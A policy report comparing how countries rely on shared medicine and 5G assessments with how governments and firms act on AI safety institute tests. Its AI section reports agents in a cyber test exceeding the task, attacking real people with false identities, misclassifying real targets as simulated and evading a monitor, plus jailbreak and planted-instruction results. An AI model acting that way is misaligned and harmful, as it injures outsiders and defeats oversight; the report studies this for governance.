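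In January 2025 the EU began to apply a regulation that replaces, for some medicines, the voluntary network. It first covered new cancer medicines and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, and will extend to medicines for rare diseases in January 2028, according to *Public Health Decision-Maker Perspective on Joint Clinical Assessments*. The states first agree on the questions, the company submits evidence to answer them, and the national agencies adopt a joint report. Each state must give the report "due consideration" in its own assessment but may reach its own conclusion. Economic evaluation, pricing and reimbursement remain national decisions, as *EU HTA Regulation and Joint Clinical Assessment* explains.

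Observers expect most states to accept the reports, according to *Implementing the EU HTA regulation*, a study based on interviews with patients, officials and companies. It also describes a fear that agencies will demand extra evidence or cherry-pick the results they prefer. Some selection is legitimate because countries use different treatments. If Poland treats a cancer with drug A and Denmark with drug B, each needs a different comparison from the same report. A Danish agency would be cherry-picking if it quoted the comparison with drug A only because the new medicine looked worse in that comparison, which would help Denmark bargain down the price.

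It is too early to calculate a meaningful adoption rate under the regulation. The EMA's standard assessment takes 210 days, according to slides its international affairs office presented at a webinar of the drug industry association IFPMA (2024), and the clock stops while a company answers questions. A company that applied in January 2025 was unlikely to be approved before the autumn, and states decide whether to pay for a medicine only after approval. By December 2026, few medicines could have completed both the joint assessment and national decisions in most of the EU. The first two years can show whether agencies deliver reports on time, but not yet whether the reports change what countries pay for.

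### The Caribbean Regulatory System

Small states have more reason to share assessments, because they often cannot do their own. In *Addressing the challenges of regulatory systems strengthening in small states*, Preston, Freitas Dias and colleagues (2020) found that regulatory capacity in the Americas tends to be lower in countries with smaller populations and lower total economic output. It does not seem to depend on income per person, so a rich island may still have nobody who can assess a medicine. The same is probably true of AI, because a country of 300,000 people would struggle to staff a testing institute even if it were rich.

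The Caribbean Regulatory System (CRS) reviews medicines for 15 states with about 17 million inhabitants. Liberti, Extavour and colleagues report in *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines* (2020) that the CRS belongs to the region's public health agency and began with one full-time technical officer and one or two part-time colleagues. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and in November 2019 the CRS began charging manufacturers $300 and importers $150 per application. Fifty applications a year would bring in at most $15,000, which would not pay for one officer. Its manager, Rian Extavour, said in DIA Global Forum's *Healthy People, Healthy Spaces, Healthy Caribbean* (2023) that the foundation and the Pan American Health Organization were still funding it.

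The CRS can review medicines with such a small staff because it accepts only products that WHO or a regulator it trusts, such as the American or Brazilian one, has already approved. It checks that the company is offering the same product, made at the same site, and reads selected parts of the file, including data on whether the medicine stays stable in a hot, humid climate. If the review is favourable, the CRS recommends the product, and each government has 60 days to accept or reject the recommendation.

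The CRS's median time from application to recommendation rose from 57.5 days in 2017 to 148 days in 2018, after its only full-time officer left and the post stood empty for about three months. The CRS also received more products that needed a longer check in 2018, which may explain part of the increase. Still, an AI body with only one specialist in, say, biological risks would be just as exposed to a resignation.

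The CRS can count its recommendations much more easily than it can measure their effects. It had recommended 353 products by June 2025, according to The Voice's *CARPHA strengthens medicine and vaccine oversight across the Caribbean* (2025). Liberti and colleagues, who studied its first two years, had no data on uptake by individual states, although their data form had a field for each state's final acceptance. A later study, *Pharmaceutical procurement among public sector procurers in CARICOM*, found that the CRS had recommended more than 100 products but that few national governments had bought them.

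Purchases may understate adoption, because a government can approve a medicine and keep buying a competing brand. Weak national law probably also explains part of the gap. An analysis cited by Liberti and colleagues found that only 55% of countries in the non-Latin Caribbean legally required medicines to be approved before sale. In the others, an importer does not need a CRS recommendation, and the ministry may have no procedure for accepting one. Extavour acknowledged that national decisions could be slow and could vary, though she saw some countries using the reviews informally. According to WHO, the Bahamas has been working on a fast approval route for every product the CRS recommends.

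### WHO's collaborative registration procedure

WHO has run a similar procedure for many more countries since 2013. A company sends a national regulator the same file it submitted to WHO or to a strict regulator such as the EMA. With the company's consent, WHO gives the national regulator the full, confidential assessment and inspection reports. The regulator promises to decide within 90 working days of receiving the reports and to announce the decision within another 30 days, according to WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*.

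The Gates Foundation, the European Commission, several governments and other donors pay for part of WHO's work on medicines regulation. Manufacturers pay fees for its assessments, and more than 500 of them have paid $144 million since 2017, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). The fees have not risen in that time, although the work has grown. The department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 after cuts in foreign aid.

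By the end of that year, countries had registered products through the procedure 1,712 times. WHO also publishes how often they met the deadline:

| Registered within 90 days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products that WHO had assessed | 58% | 69% | 53% |
| Products that a strict regulator had assessed | 35% | 46% | 67% |

Regulators thus broke their promise in roughly a third to a half of cases in 2025. The true share may be higher if the percentages leave out applications still waiting for a decision. By August 2024, countries had registered WHO-assessed medicines and vaccines in response to 1,050 of 1,620 submissions (65%), according to WHO slides from the IFPMA webinar. The rest may have been pending, withdrawn or rejected. The slides list low uptake, unresponsive regulators and special national requirements among the procedure's problems.

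The slides give a median time to registration of 77 working days, or about 15 weeks, for products that WHO had assessed, and 154 working days for products that strict regulators had assessed. Many products in the second group are newer and more complicated. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2026) gives lower medians for that group, of 121 working days in 2024 and 111 in 2025. All these figures include the time companies took to answer questions, so regulators did not cause the whole delay.

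Without such a procedure, countries usually wait much longer. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* found that 4 to 7 years typically passed between a product's first application anywhere and its registration in the last of 20 sub-Saharan countries. That period includes the first regulator's work and the time before companies applied in Africa, so using it as the baseline overstates how much time the procedure saves. Roldão Santos reports that most national regulators that used the WHO procedure said it saved them about 180 days. This is a fairer comparison, but it depends on the regulators' own estimates.

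The Caribbean target of 60 calendar days is less than half as long as WHO's 90 working days (18 weeks). But WHO's deadline has been more useful for judging adoption, because WHO measures whether countries meet it. An AI body could measure this too, with little effort, by recording when each member receives a recommendation and when it decides.

Countries that rely on a shared assessment can also decide much faster. Zambia and Zimbabwe relied on a European assessment of lenacapavir, an injectable and tablet medicine that prevents HIV infection, and approved it in 12 and 18 working days. South Africa's regulator, one of the strongest in Africa, did not wait for that assessment. It received its application in March 2025 and approved the medicine at the end of October. Zambia approved it on 4 November, so relying on others delayed its decision by only about a week. It helped that the EMA, WHO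 and the company had been planning the procedure since 2024, and that the European scheme lets experts from the countries that will use a medicine join the assessment and comment on drafts. A ministry might likewise need less persuading about an AI test that its own engineer had watched.

Countries accepted the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine even faster. Within 15 days of WHO's emergency approval on 15 February 2021, 101 of 145 countries had approved it or allowed its import, according to Azatyan (2022). The WHO procedure's ordinary deadline is more than eight times that long.

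### The AstraZeneca suspensions

The EMA, which is funded mostly by fees from drug companies and partly by the EU budget, had recommended the same vaccine for all adults. The EU authorised it on 29 January 2021, which allowed every member state to use it but did not oblige any to offer it. According to *'Erring on the side of rare events'*, ten European countries decided at first not to give it to people over 65 because the main trial had included too few older people to show how well it protected them.

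In March doctors reported blood clots in people who had recently had the vaccine. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* recounts that by 10 March the EMA knew of 30 cases among about 5 million recipients and said this rate was no higher than in the general population. The EMA opened a formal investigation the next day. By 16 March, 17 of the 27 member states had suspended the vaccine, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain. On 18 March the EMA announced that the vaccine was safe and its benefits outweighed its risks (*Information and vaccine hesitancy* lists the countries and dates).

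Most of the states that had paused resumed after about a week, so the EMA's verdict evidently influenced them. But many did not return to its original advice. Denmark dropped the vaccine altogether, and most EU countries set age limits. The EMA left the approved age range unchanged, while Italy and many others came to recommend the vaccine only for people over 60, according to *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60*. Within a few months, European governments had switched from withholding the vaccine from older people to withholding it from younger ones. *Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19* describes how the German vaccine committee changed its advice several times as evidence came in.

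Governments paused vaccination because they did not yet know how large the risk was. *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* distinguishes a known risk from an uncertain one, where doctors see an association between the vaccine and a harm but cannot say whether the vaccine caused it. Officials who continued vaccinating could be blamed for the next blood clot, but nobody could name the people who would catch COVID-19 during a week's pause. Once several large countries had paused, health ministers who continued also had to explain why.

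Critics of the pause argued, with good reason, that COVID-19 was killing many more people than the clots and that a suspension could frighten people away from vaccines in general. In a poll of about 8,000 people in seven countries, taken as the suspensions spread, people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call the vaccine unsafe than safe. But the governments had noticed something real. The EMA later accepted a possible link between the vaccine and very rare clots that occur with low levels of blood platelets. Total clot numbers had looked normal because common clots outnumbered this unusual kind.

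The later age limits are easier to defend than the suspensions, because countries can agree on the risk and still need different rules. Suppose a vaccine causes one serious clot per 100,000 people under 40. Among the same people, it might prevent ten hospital admissions in a country with many infections but only one in a country with few. If the second country will receive a different vaccine next week, it has a good reason to wait. The EMA could not write one age limit that suited both countries, but it could have published the comparison of benefits and risks by age and infection rate at the start. A shared AI body could similarly publish a model's error rate, along with the number of cases and the staffing level at which the body's advice would change.

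### The EU's 5G toolbox

Mobile networks carry emergency calls, police data and much of a country's business, so a hostile supplier could do great damage. On 29 January 2020, a group of officials from the EU's member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adopted recommended measures called the 5G toolbox. Governments and the EU paid for this work from their ordinary budgets. The officials assessed risks to networks in general and did not test particular products, so the toolbox resembles a shared AI body less than the medicine cases do.

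The EU's 5G toolbox advised governments to assess suppliers and restrict those they considered high-risk. It also advised them to exclude these suppliers, if necessary, from the most sensitive parts of a network, such as the core that routes traffic, according to ENISA's *Report on the EU 5G Toolbox Implementation by Member States Published*. Each government decided which suppliers were high-risk, so a state could accept the toolbox in full without restricting any of them.

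The first progress report, published in July 2020, relied entirely on information from the states themselves. A large majority of states were giving their regulators stronger powers, but many were still working on measures for high-risk suppliers, according to 5G Observatory's *5G cybersecurity toolbox implementation*. That October, the heads of government called on states to apply the restrictions, according to Industrial Cyber's *EU publishes second report on member states' progress in implementing Toolbox*.

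The second report appeared on 15 June 2023, almost three and a half years after the toolbox. By then, 24 of the 27 member states (89%) had adopted or were preparing laws that let them assess and restrict suppliers, but only 10 (37%) had imposed restrictions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted report on Member States' progress in implementing the EU Toolbox*. The 89% figure overstates formal adoption because it includes states that were still preparing laws.

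Governments had strong reasons to delay. Operators had already installed equipment from Huawei and ZTE, the two Chinese suppliers that most worried the Commission, and would have to remove working antennas and pay for new ones. A government might also fear losing exports to China. The benefit of replacing the equipment was harder to see, because a network with a risky supplier can run normally for years and those who pay for the replacement never find out which attacks it prevented.

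The Commission responded by putting more pressure on the member states. In *Implementation of the 5G cybersecurity Toolbox* (2023), it said it was "strongly concerned" about certain suppliers, and it applied the toolbox to its own communications and funding. In January 2026 it proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU make restrictions on high-risk suppliers compulsory for mobile networks. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before the proposal becomes law. Voluntary advice took six years to lead even to a proposal for a binding rule, which is a long time for mobile networks and far too long for frontier AI models.

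### Cost, urgency, capacity and law

The table compares the cases by four conditions that might explain the results.

| Case | Cost of following | Urgency | Local capacity | Legal duty | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European HTA reports | Low if the comparison fits | Low | Mostly high | None before 2025, then "due consideration" | Too early for a rate |
| Caribbean reviews | Low | Usually low | Very low | None, but a 60-day target | 353 products recommended by June 2025; few purchases in an earlier study |
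| WHO procedure | Low | Usually low | Mostly low | Voluntary promise to decide in 90 working days | 53% or 67% on time in 2025 |
| WHO's emergency approval of AstraZeneca | Low | Very high | Mixed | None | 101 of 145 countries within 15 days |
| EMA advice on AstraZeneca | Political blame for side effects | Very high | High | None to use the vaccine | 17 of 27 states suspended it |
| 5G toolbox | High | No deadline | High | None by 2023 | 10 of 27 states imposed restrictions by June 2023 |

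Ten of 27 states kept using AstraZeneca's vaccine in mid-March 2021, and ten of 27 had restricted 5G suppliers by 2023, so the adoption rate was 37% in both cases. But the vaccine figure comes from one bad week, after which most states resumed use, while the 5G figure follows more than three years of slow progress. Any adoption rate quoted for an AI body would need a date and a definition of adoption.

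Cost seems to be the biggest reason for the difference. A regulator that accepts a WHO report saves months of work and usually gains a medicine its patients want. A government that followed the 5G advice had to impose large costs on its own telephone companies. Conditions on the use of AI will often be closer to the 5G case. In the benefits office, following the advice to keep clerks in charge of every change would take 12 full-time staff, and the ministry would save only the cost of a test it would probably never have run.

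Urgency made governments act quickly, but not always as advised. In February 2021, 101 countries accepted WHO's assessment within 15 days, but in March, 17 countries acted before the EMA had finished its assessment. In an emergency, governments seem to follow a shared body when it has an answer ready. If it needs another week, they act without it, and it then has to persuade them to change course. After an AI incident, a preliminary recommendation on the first day might have more influence than a much better one a week later.

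Governments with low capacity are more willing to rely on others but less able to act on the recommendations they receive. Zambia could approve lenacapavir in 12 days because it had a regulator that could read the reports and issue a decision. Some small states have no staff who work only on medicines. High-capacity governments such as Germany and Denmark had experts who could reach their own view of the AstraZeneca data. The most reliable followers of a shared AI body might therefore be middle-sized administrations that can read a technical report but would struggle to produce one.

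The cases give the least evidence about the effect of a legal duty, because no government in them had to follow the advice. WHO's voluntary deadline has probably helped, though regulators often miss it without penalty. The European duty to consider joint reports will be a better test, since it applies to 27 states at once and leaves them free to make their own final decisions. It resembles FedRAMP's presumption of adequacy but requires less of the agencies that use the report.

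### Where the comparison with AI fails

Reliance in medicine depends on the product staying the same. WHO and the CRS both check that a company is offering exactly what the first regulator approved, and a tablet made in 2026 should match one made in 2020. If the company changes a product after registration, countries in the WHO procedure aim to decide on the change within 30 working days, or six weeks. In 2025 the median first registration of a product approved by a strict regulator took 111 working days, about five months. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in about four months. If countries took as long over advice on AI models, many would still have been considering advice on the first model when the second came out.

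Assessors can also improve their advice about a product as people use it, provided the product stays the same. Regulators learned about the AstraZeneca clots only after millions of people had received the vaccine, and they could apply what they learned to the remaining doses. If a benefits office discovers after four months that an AI model overwrites addresses, the developer may already be selling a newer model. Testers could still use the office's report to choose questions for the new model, but the ministry could not learn from it how often the new model makes the same mistake.

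Medicine also has many more suppliers. Several companies often make the same generic drug, and European governments that paused AstraZeneca had other vaccines, although not enough of them. Even in 5G, operators could buy from Ericsson or Nokia. Only a few companies make frontier models, and a ministry that built its claims service around one model might need months to switch to another. The difficulty of switching matters most when the advice is not to use a model at all. A ministry can more easily accept a condition such as clerk approval, because it keeps the model.

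A drug company needs each country's permission to sell there, so it has to submit its file to the regulator, who can read the shared assessment before deciding. AI developers can usually sell access over the internet without asking a national authority first. Most countries are therefore in a similar position on AI to the Caribbean states that don't require approval for medicines. The shared advice may be good, but no official has to read it before people start using the product. Governments could change this for their own purchases by requiring their buyers to consult the assessment body before signing a contract.

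A government that sets aside medical advice mostly puts its own residents at risk. Denmark's neighbours had some interest in its vaccination rate because infections cross borders, but Danes bore most of the consequences of dropping AstraZeneca. By contrast, if one member country lets companies run an AI model without monitoring, and that model can break into computer networks, criminals could use it against hospitals in another member country that followed every recommendation. The second country would have taken the precautions and been attacked anyway, so it would have less reason to keep taking them.

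The 5G case is closer to this problem, because European networks connect with each other and the Commission treated weak national rules as a danger to the whole Union. Voluntary advice also worked most slowly in this case. A shared AI body might reasonably let each member decide how its benefits office uses a model, since any spoiled records would stay within that country. For models that could help attack other countries, members would have reason to want at least advance notice before another member deviates from the shared assessment, and some would probably want a right to object.

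## What governments and firms have done with AI assessments so far

AI has a much shorter record of outside assessment than medicine or telecoms. AISI opened in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 frontier models by March 2026, according to DSIT (2026), the British science department that runs it. In response to such a test, a developer can change its model, a government can change its own use of AI or its advice to others, and a firm that deploys the model can change its contracts or settings.

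Developers have probably fixed many of the weaknesses AISI reported to them, although most of the evidence for this comes from the developers themselves and the British government. Governments have issued new advice after some tests, but their best-known bans, which were on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, began months before the US centre published its tests of DeepSeek's models. There is hardly any public evidence about how firms that deploy AI models have used assessments.

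### Weaknesses fixed before release

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 27 March 2026 that AISI had found "a large number" of weaknesses that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the department's annual report, which puts the number found before release at "dozens".

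Neither figure measures how many weaknesses the developers left unfixed. The minister's answer would still be true if AISI had reported 40 weaknesses and a developer had fixed the 30 that needed only a better filter but not the ten that required retraining the model. The department's key indicators don't measure this either. AISI falls under the heading "technology you can trust", whose only indicator is the share of adults who report seeing potentially harmful content online.

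The most specific claim is about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. CEPA probably overstates the danger, since somebody who gets past a chatbot's filters still needs materials and laboratory skills. OpenAI made a more modest claim in September 2025. It said that AISI had sent more than a dozen reports, some of which led to engineering fixes and others to changes in enforcement or in the training of its filters.

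That year, the US centre also found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the weaknesses could let an attacker take over a session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also compares the safeguards on two models released six months apart. Getting past the later model's safeguards took about 40 times more expert effort. AISI's reports may have contributed to this improvement, but so may the developers' own testers, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed.

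### Mythos 5 and Anthropic's reply

AISI's work on Anthropic's Mythos 5 exposed a fault in how the model behaved. This is a harder problem than a gap in a filter, which a developer can often fix quickly.

In late July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs went beyond the task and took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

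GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two actions, both in one run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with one of Sol's 35. The 21% is not a general failure rate. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules, but other agents had everything they needed to solve it properly and misbehaved anyway.

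AISI investigated further and published the results on 23 October. The Indian Express reports that researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. The model would classify an attack as harmful and then carry it out, or would wrongly classify the target as simulated. It never classified a simulated target as real.

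AISI found similar behaviour in other models, including GPT-6 Astra. It cautioned that it had studied only cyber tests, and that a model's written reasoning cannot establish exactly what drove its actions. The result could still help someone drafting conditions for a model's use. Requiring the benefits office to tell the model that its claimants were real people might give little protection, but withholding write permission would work whether or not the model treated them as real.

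Anthropic assessed the transcripts itself, as it had said it would. It replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the failures were worth studying because they might not be specific to cyber incidents. It acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed the problem, because the model's false reasoning made the actions look justified. Both statements can be true if another monitor would have caught it. A customer would then need to know which monitors cover the version it buys.

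Anthropic thus accepted the finding and reported a further weakness itself, which is more than it had to do to protect its image. OpenAI also confirmed AISI's findings about the incident, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. It is less clear what either company changed in response. Anthropic's reply, as The Indian Express reported it, described no specific change to Mythos 5.

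The best-documented changes were at AISI itself. It began building tighter internet access controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and it added checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. A shared body would need such precautions from the start, since a developer could cite a similar incident as a reason to withhold its next model.

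### After the April evaluation of Mythos Preview

AISI's evaluation of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, attracted more attention from governments. Anthropic had already decided the model was too dangerous to release, so the evaluation did not cause that restriction. CEPA says that AISI was the only organisation outside the US with access to judge the model's safety, and that within a week it warned that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. AISI summarised its results more cautiously, reporting continued improvement on hacking exercises and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

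Several official responses followed, in Britain and abroad, but few have a documented connection with the evaluation.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Reported link to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Britain says it will work with France, Germany, Canada and other "middle powers" on AI security | The technology secretary said the evaluation had drawn interest abroad |
| 21 May | A British cyber newsletter points readers to a ministerial letter to businesses about AI | The newsletter mentions AISI's work alongside the letter |
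| 25 May | AISI and its Australian counterpart agree to share research and best practice | None |
| 30 June | Britain and Germany issue a joint statement on AI safety | None |
| 12 October | Britain plans wider use of frontier models to defend government systems | None; the plan followed a series of incidents with AI agents |
| 31 October | Deadline for the largest eurozone banks to show how they will defend against AI-driven attacks | None |

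The best evidence of influence abroad is technology secretary Liz Kendall's remark that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But a government can be interested in AISI's methods without adopting any of its advice. Most foreign ministries could not run Mythos Preview, so they had no use of their own to restrict and could act on the evaluation only by improving their defences.

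Even in Britain, it is hard to tell which measures the evaluation caused. The department's May newsletter (DSIT, 2026) mentions the letter to businesses and AISI's work in the same sentence but does not say that one led to the other. By October, ministers also had to respond to that summer's attacks by AI agents.

Under Narayan's October measures, the government would make more use of frontier models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Officials had already found and patched more than 400 software flaws in internal exercises, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, and a monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Narayan also promised to amend a cyber security bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of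 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The criticism is fair for developers, but faster repairs can protect a benefits office even if developers have no new duties.

The link from testing to advice is easier to see in Washington. In October, the US centre and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act without instruction during training or testing. The practices draw on the centre's experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They include detecting and stopping the behaviour, and confirming containment before an agent resumes work. The centre turned test experience into recommendations, as a shared body would, but the recommendations were for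 developers and included nothing a welfare ministry could adopt.

The NCSC's same-day advice on Zero Energy remains the clearest British case of a government agency acting on an AI assessment. Its officials could prepare because they had reviewed the test's design. A foreign agency that first learned of the results from AISI's website would probably have needed longer.

### The DeepSeek bans

DeepSeek provides a useful test of whether governments wait for technical evidence before they restrict a model. In January 2025 its chatbot became popular around the world, and governments started to restrict it within weeks. The US centre published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. By then, at least five governments or their regulators had acted:

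- Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek on 30 January to stop processing Italian users' data, because it considered the company's answers about privacy inadequate.
- Taiwan told government agencies not to use DeepSeek, citing information security and the transfer of data abroad.
- Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices on 4 February, on national security grounds.
- South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads in mid-February.
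- The Czech government banned DeepSeek from public administration in July, on cyber security grounds.

These governments acted before the US centre's evaluation existed. Most objected mainly to where users' data might go and who could demand it, which the evaluation did not measure. The centre tested the models' abilities, their resistance to misuse and their political bias. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. An agent built on that DeepSeek model was also 12 times more likely than the American models to obey harmful instructions planted by an outsider.

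Those results would have been most useful to organisations that the bans hardly affected. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a hospital can run one on its own computers and send nothing to China. That would address Australia's and Italy's concerns about data, but an agent built on the model could still follow instructions hidden in a patient's letter. A condition of use based on the evaluation might bar the agent from both opening outside documents and sending email in the same session.

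No later ban is known to cite the evaluation as its legal basis, though officials may have read it. Some would have had reason to be wary of it, because the tester was part of the US Commerce Department and compared a Chinese competitor with American products. The 94% figure could still be right, and outsiders can check much of the work because the weights are public. But a body that answered to several governments would find it easier to persuade others.

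South Korea's regulator also got a developer to change its behaviour, which voluntary testers rarely can. It blocked downloads of DeepSeek's app for about ten weeks and allowed them again in late April 2025, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy terms. The regulator had legal authority over the app in its own market, and it asked for changes that DeepSeek could make without retraining a model.

### Firms that use the models

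No deploying firm is publicly known to have purchasing rules that exclude models AISI has not tested, and no insurer is publicly known to charge a firm more for using one. Either would show that the firm relied on a public assessment. Cloud marketplaces provide no clear example either, since FedRAMP does not assess how a model behaves. There is also no known survey of whether an institute's findings led firms to change their settings.

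Financial regulators have started asking firms about frontier AI, but this may not fill the gap. The European Central Bank set the October deadline in the table, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed how firms use models with cyber abilities and concluded that the benefit depended on governance, controls and human oversight, not on which model a firm chose, according to the law firm TLT (2026). A bank that followed this advice might improve its controls without consulting a public test of any model.

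Firms also have practical reasons to ignore the tests. An insurer that wants a model to settle car claims needs to know how often the model pays the wrong amount. But AISI's best-known results concern hacking, with safeguards off, and the joint international tests did not name their models. Public buyers face a similar gap. In September the British government published a toolkit to help each of them assess the risks of its own project, in nine categories from legal compliance to security.

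Invited users of Mythos 5 have a much stronger reason to act. Anthropic offers the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, without the safety filters in its generally available counterpart, Fable 5, according to iTnews. AISI said that the configuration it tested was not commercially available, so its results do not apply exactly to the version these users have. Still, a security firm in the programme could reasonably restrict the model's internet access and require a person to approve any message it sends to outsiders. No firm has publicly said that it has done so because of AISI's findings.

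Firms' silence about the findings is weak evidence that they ignore them, because companies rarely publish their contracts or security settings. A security manager can read an incident report and block an agent's internet access the same afternoon without announcing it.

Many firms may want such assessments but be unable to get them in a usable form. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that users, investors and insurers need reliable ways to check that promised safeguards exist, and that publishing more would not be enough because many details should stay confidential. It proposes that independent auditors review the confidential material and publish their conclusions. But an audit helps customers only if they learn the conclusion, and the White House accord does not require companies to publish their audit results.

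Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help define what the government should require when it buys assurance for critical services, and that Britain's accreditation service could then certify firms able to provide it. They acknowledge that the government would have to widen AISI's remit. Their article also says AISI has had more success getting others to adopt Inspect, its free testing software. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, already use it. This saves them from writing their own, and they can use it without accepting any of AISI's conclusions about a model.

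### Influence or cheap fixes

Sceptics can argue that developers accept AISI's advice only when it barely disrupts their business, and much of the evidence fits this view. A repair that takes one business day does not delay a launch, and a better filter usually affects few paying customers. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled or substantially delayed a release because of an AISI finding.

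The expensive decisions to withhold models in 2026 seem to have started inside the companies. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview on its own judgement. TLT reports that OpenAI pulled the model that was to follow GPT-6 Astra over alignment failures, and Reuters attributed that decision to internal safety tests. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI kept it on the market. The simulated attacks may not have justified a withdrawal, but the case shows that an alarming public finding does not automatically lead to one.

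However, some fixes seem to have gone beyond patches. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, and that it had restructured them to deal with the underlying weakness rather than just block that attack. Redesigning safeguards takes engineers away from other work, so this is better evidence of influence than many small repairs would be. But the account comes from Anthropic, which benefits from appearing to take outsiders seriously. The 40-fold rise in the effort needed to break a model also suggests that some developer did substantial work, though AISI may have prompted only part of it.

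Developers also let AISI test more than their finished products. Since at least July 2026, AISI has tried to defeat the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models. This access suggests that the companies want more from AISI than a reassuring quote for a launch.

The evidence therefore suggests that AISI influences how developers build safeguards but has not visibly changed whether or when they release a model. AISI could test its influence better by recording, for each weakness, when it told the developer, what it recommended, roughly what the repair would cost, and whether the repair worked when retested. It could publish the totals without revealing how to exploit the weaknesses. If developers fixed 95% of the cheap weaknesses and 10% of the expensive ones, that would support the sceptics' view that developers follow AISI's advice mainly when it costs them little.

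AISI does not currently want the power to require expensive repairs. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said AISI was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" but to contribute to an industry-wide effort. AISI hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. On the same day, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not control, though no law required them to comply.

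AISI's restraint makes sense while it depends on voluntary access, because a developer that objects to a burdensome recommendation can ignore it and also decline to submit its next model. Narayan confirmed that day that AISI was testing the latest models again, after the White House had asked companies to withhold them. But he added that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

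## Where governments and firms would set recommendations aside

Developers seem to accept an assessor's advice more readily when it costs them little, and the governments and firms that use their models probably do the same. A simple formula, offered here only as an illustration, shows when a user would gain from a recommended condition of use. Suppose that without the condition there is a 2% chance each year of an accident that costs €500 million, and that the condition removes 60% of that risk. The benefit is:

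2% × €500 million × 60% = €6 million a year

The user adopts the condition if the benefit is greater than the yearly cost of following it. A self-interested user doesn't count any part of the loss that would fall on other countries. If the user has to explain a refusal in public, that burden counts in favour of adoption.

| User | Benefit to the user | Cost of the condition | Cost of explaining a refusal | Decision |
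|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low costs | €6 million | €4 million | None | Adopts |
| High costs | €6 million | €9 million | None | Refuses |
| Low costs, half the loss abroad | €3 million | €4 million | None | Refuses |
| Low costs, half the loss abroad, duty to explain | €3 million | €4 million | €2 million | Adopts |
| High costs, duty to explain | €6 million | €9 million | €2 million | Refuses |

The €2 million would be mostly political embarrassment, plus some of the officials' time. It is enough to make the user with low costs follow the recommendation again, because refusing would save that user €4 million but lose it €5 million. The user with high costs would still refuse.

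Small disagreements about risk can also change the decision. If the whole loss is domestic, the user with low costs should adopt the condition when the yearly chance of an accident exceeds about 1.3%, and the user with high costs when it exceeds 3%. Testers can often measure how many claims a model gets wrong, but they would struggle to tell a 1% yearly chance of a €500 million accident from a 3% one. A cautious government might also pay more than €6 million to avoid a loss it could not afford, while a minister who expects to leave office soon might pay less.

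### The Defense Department and Anthropic

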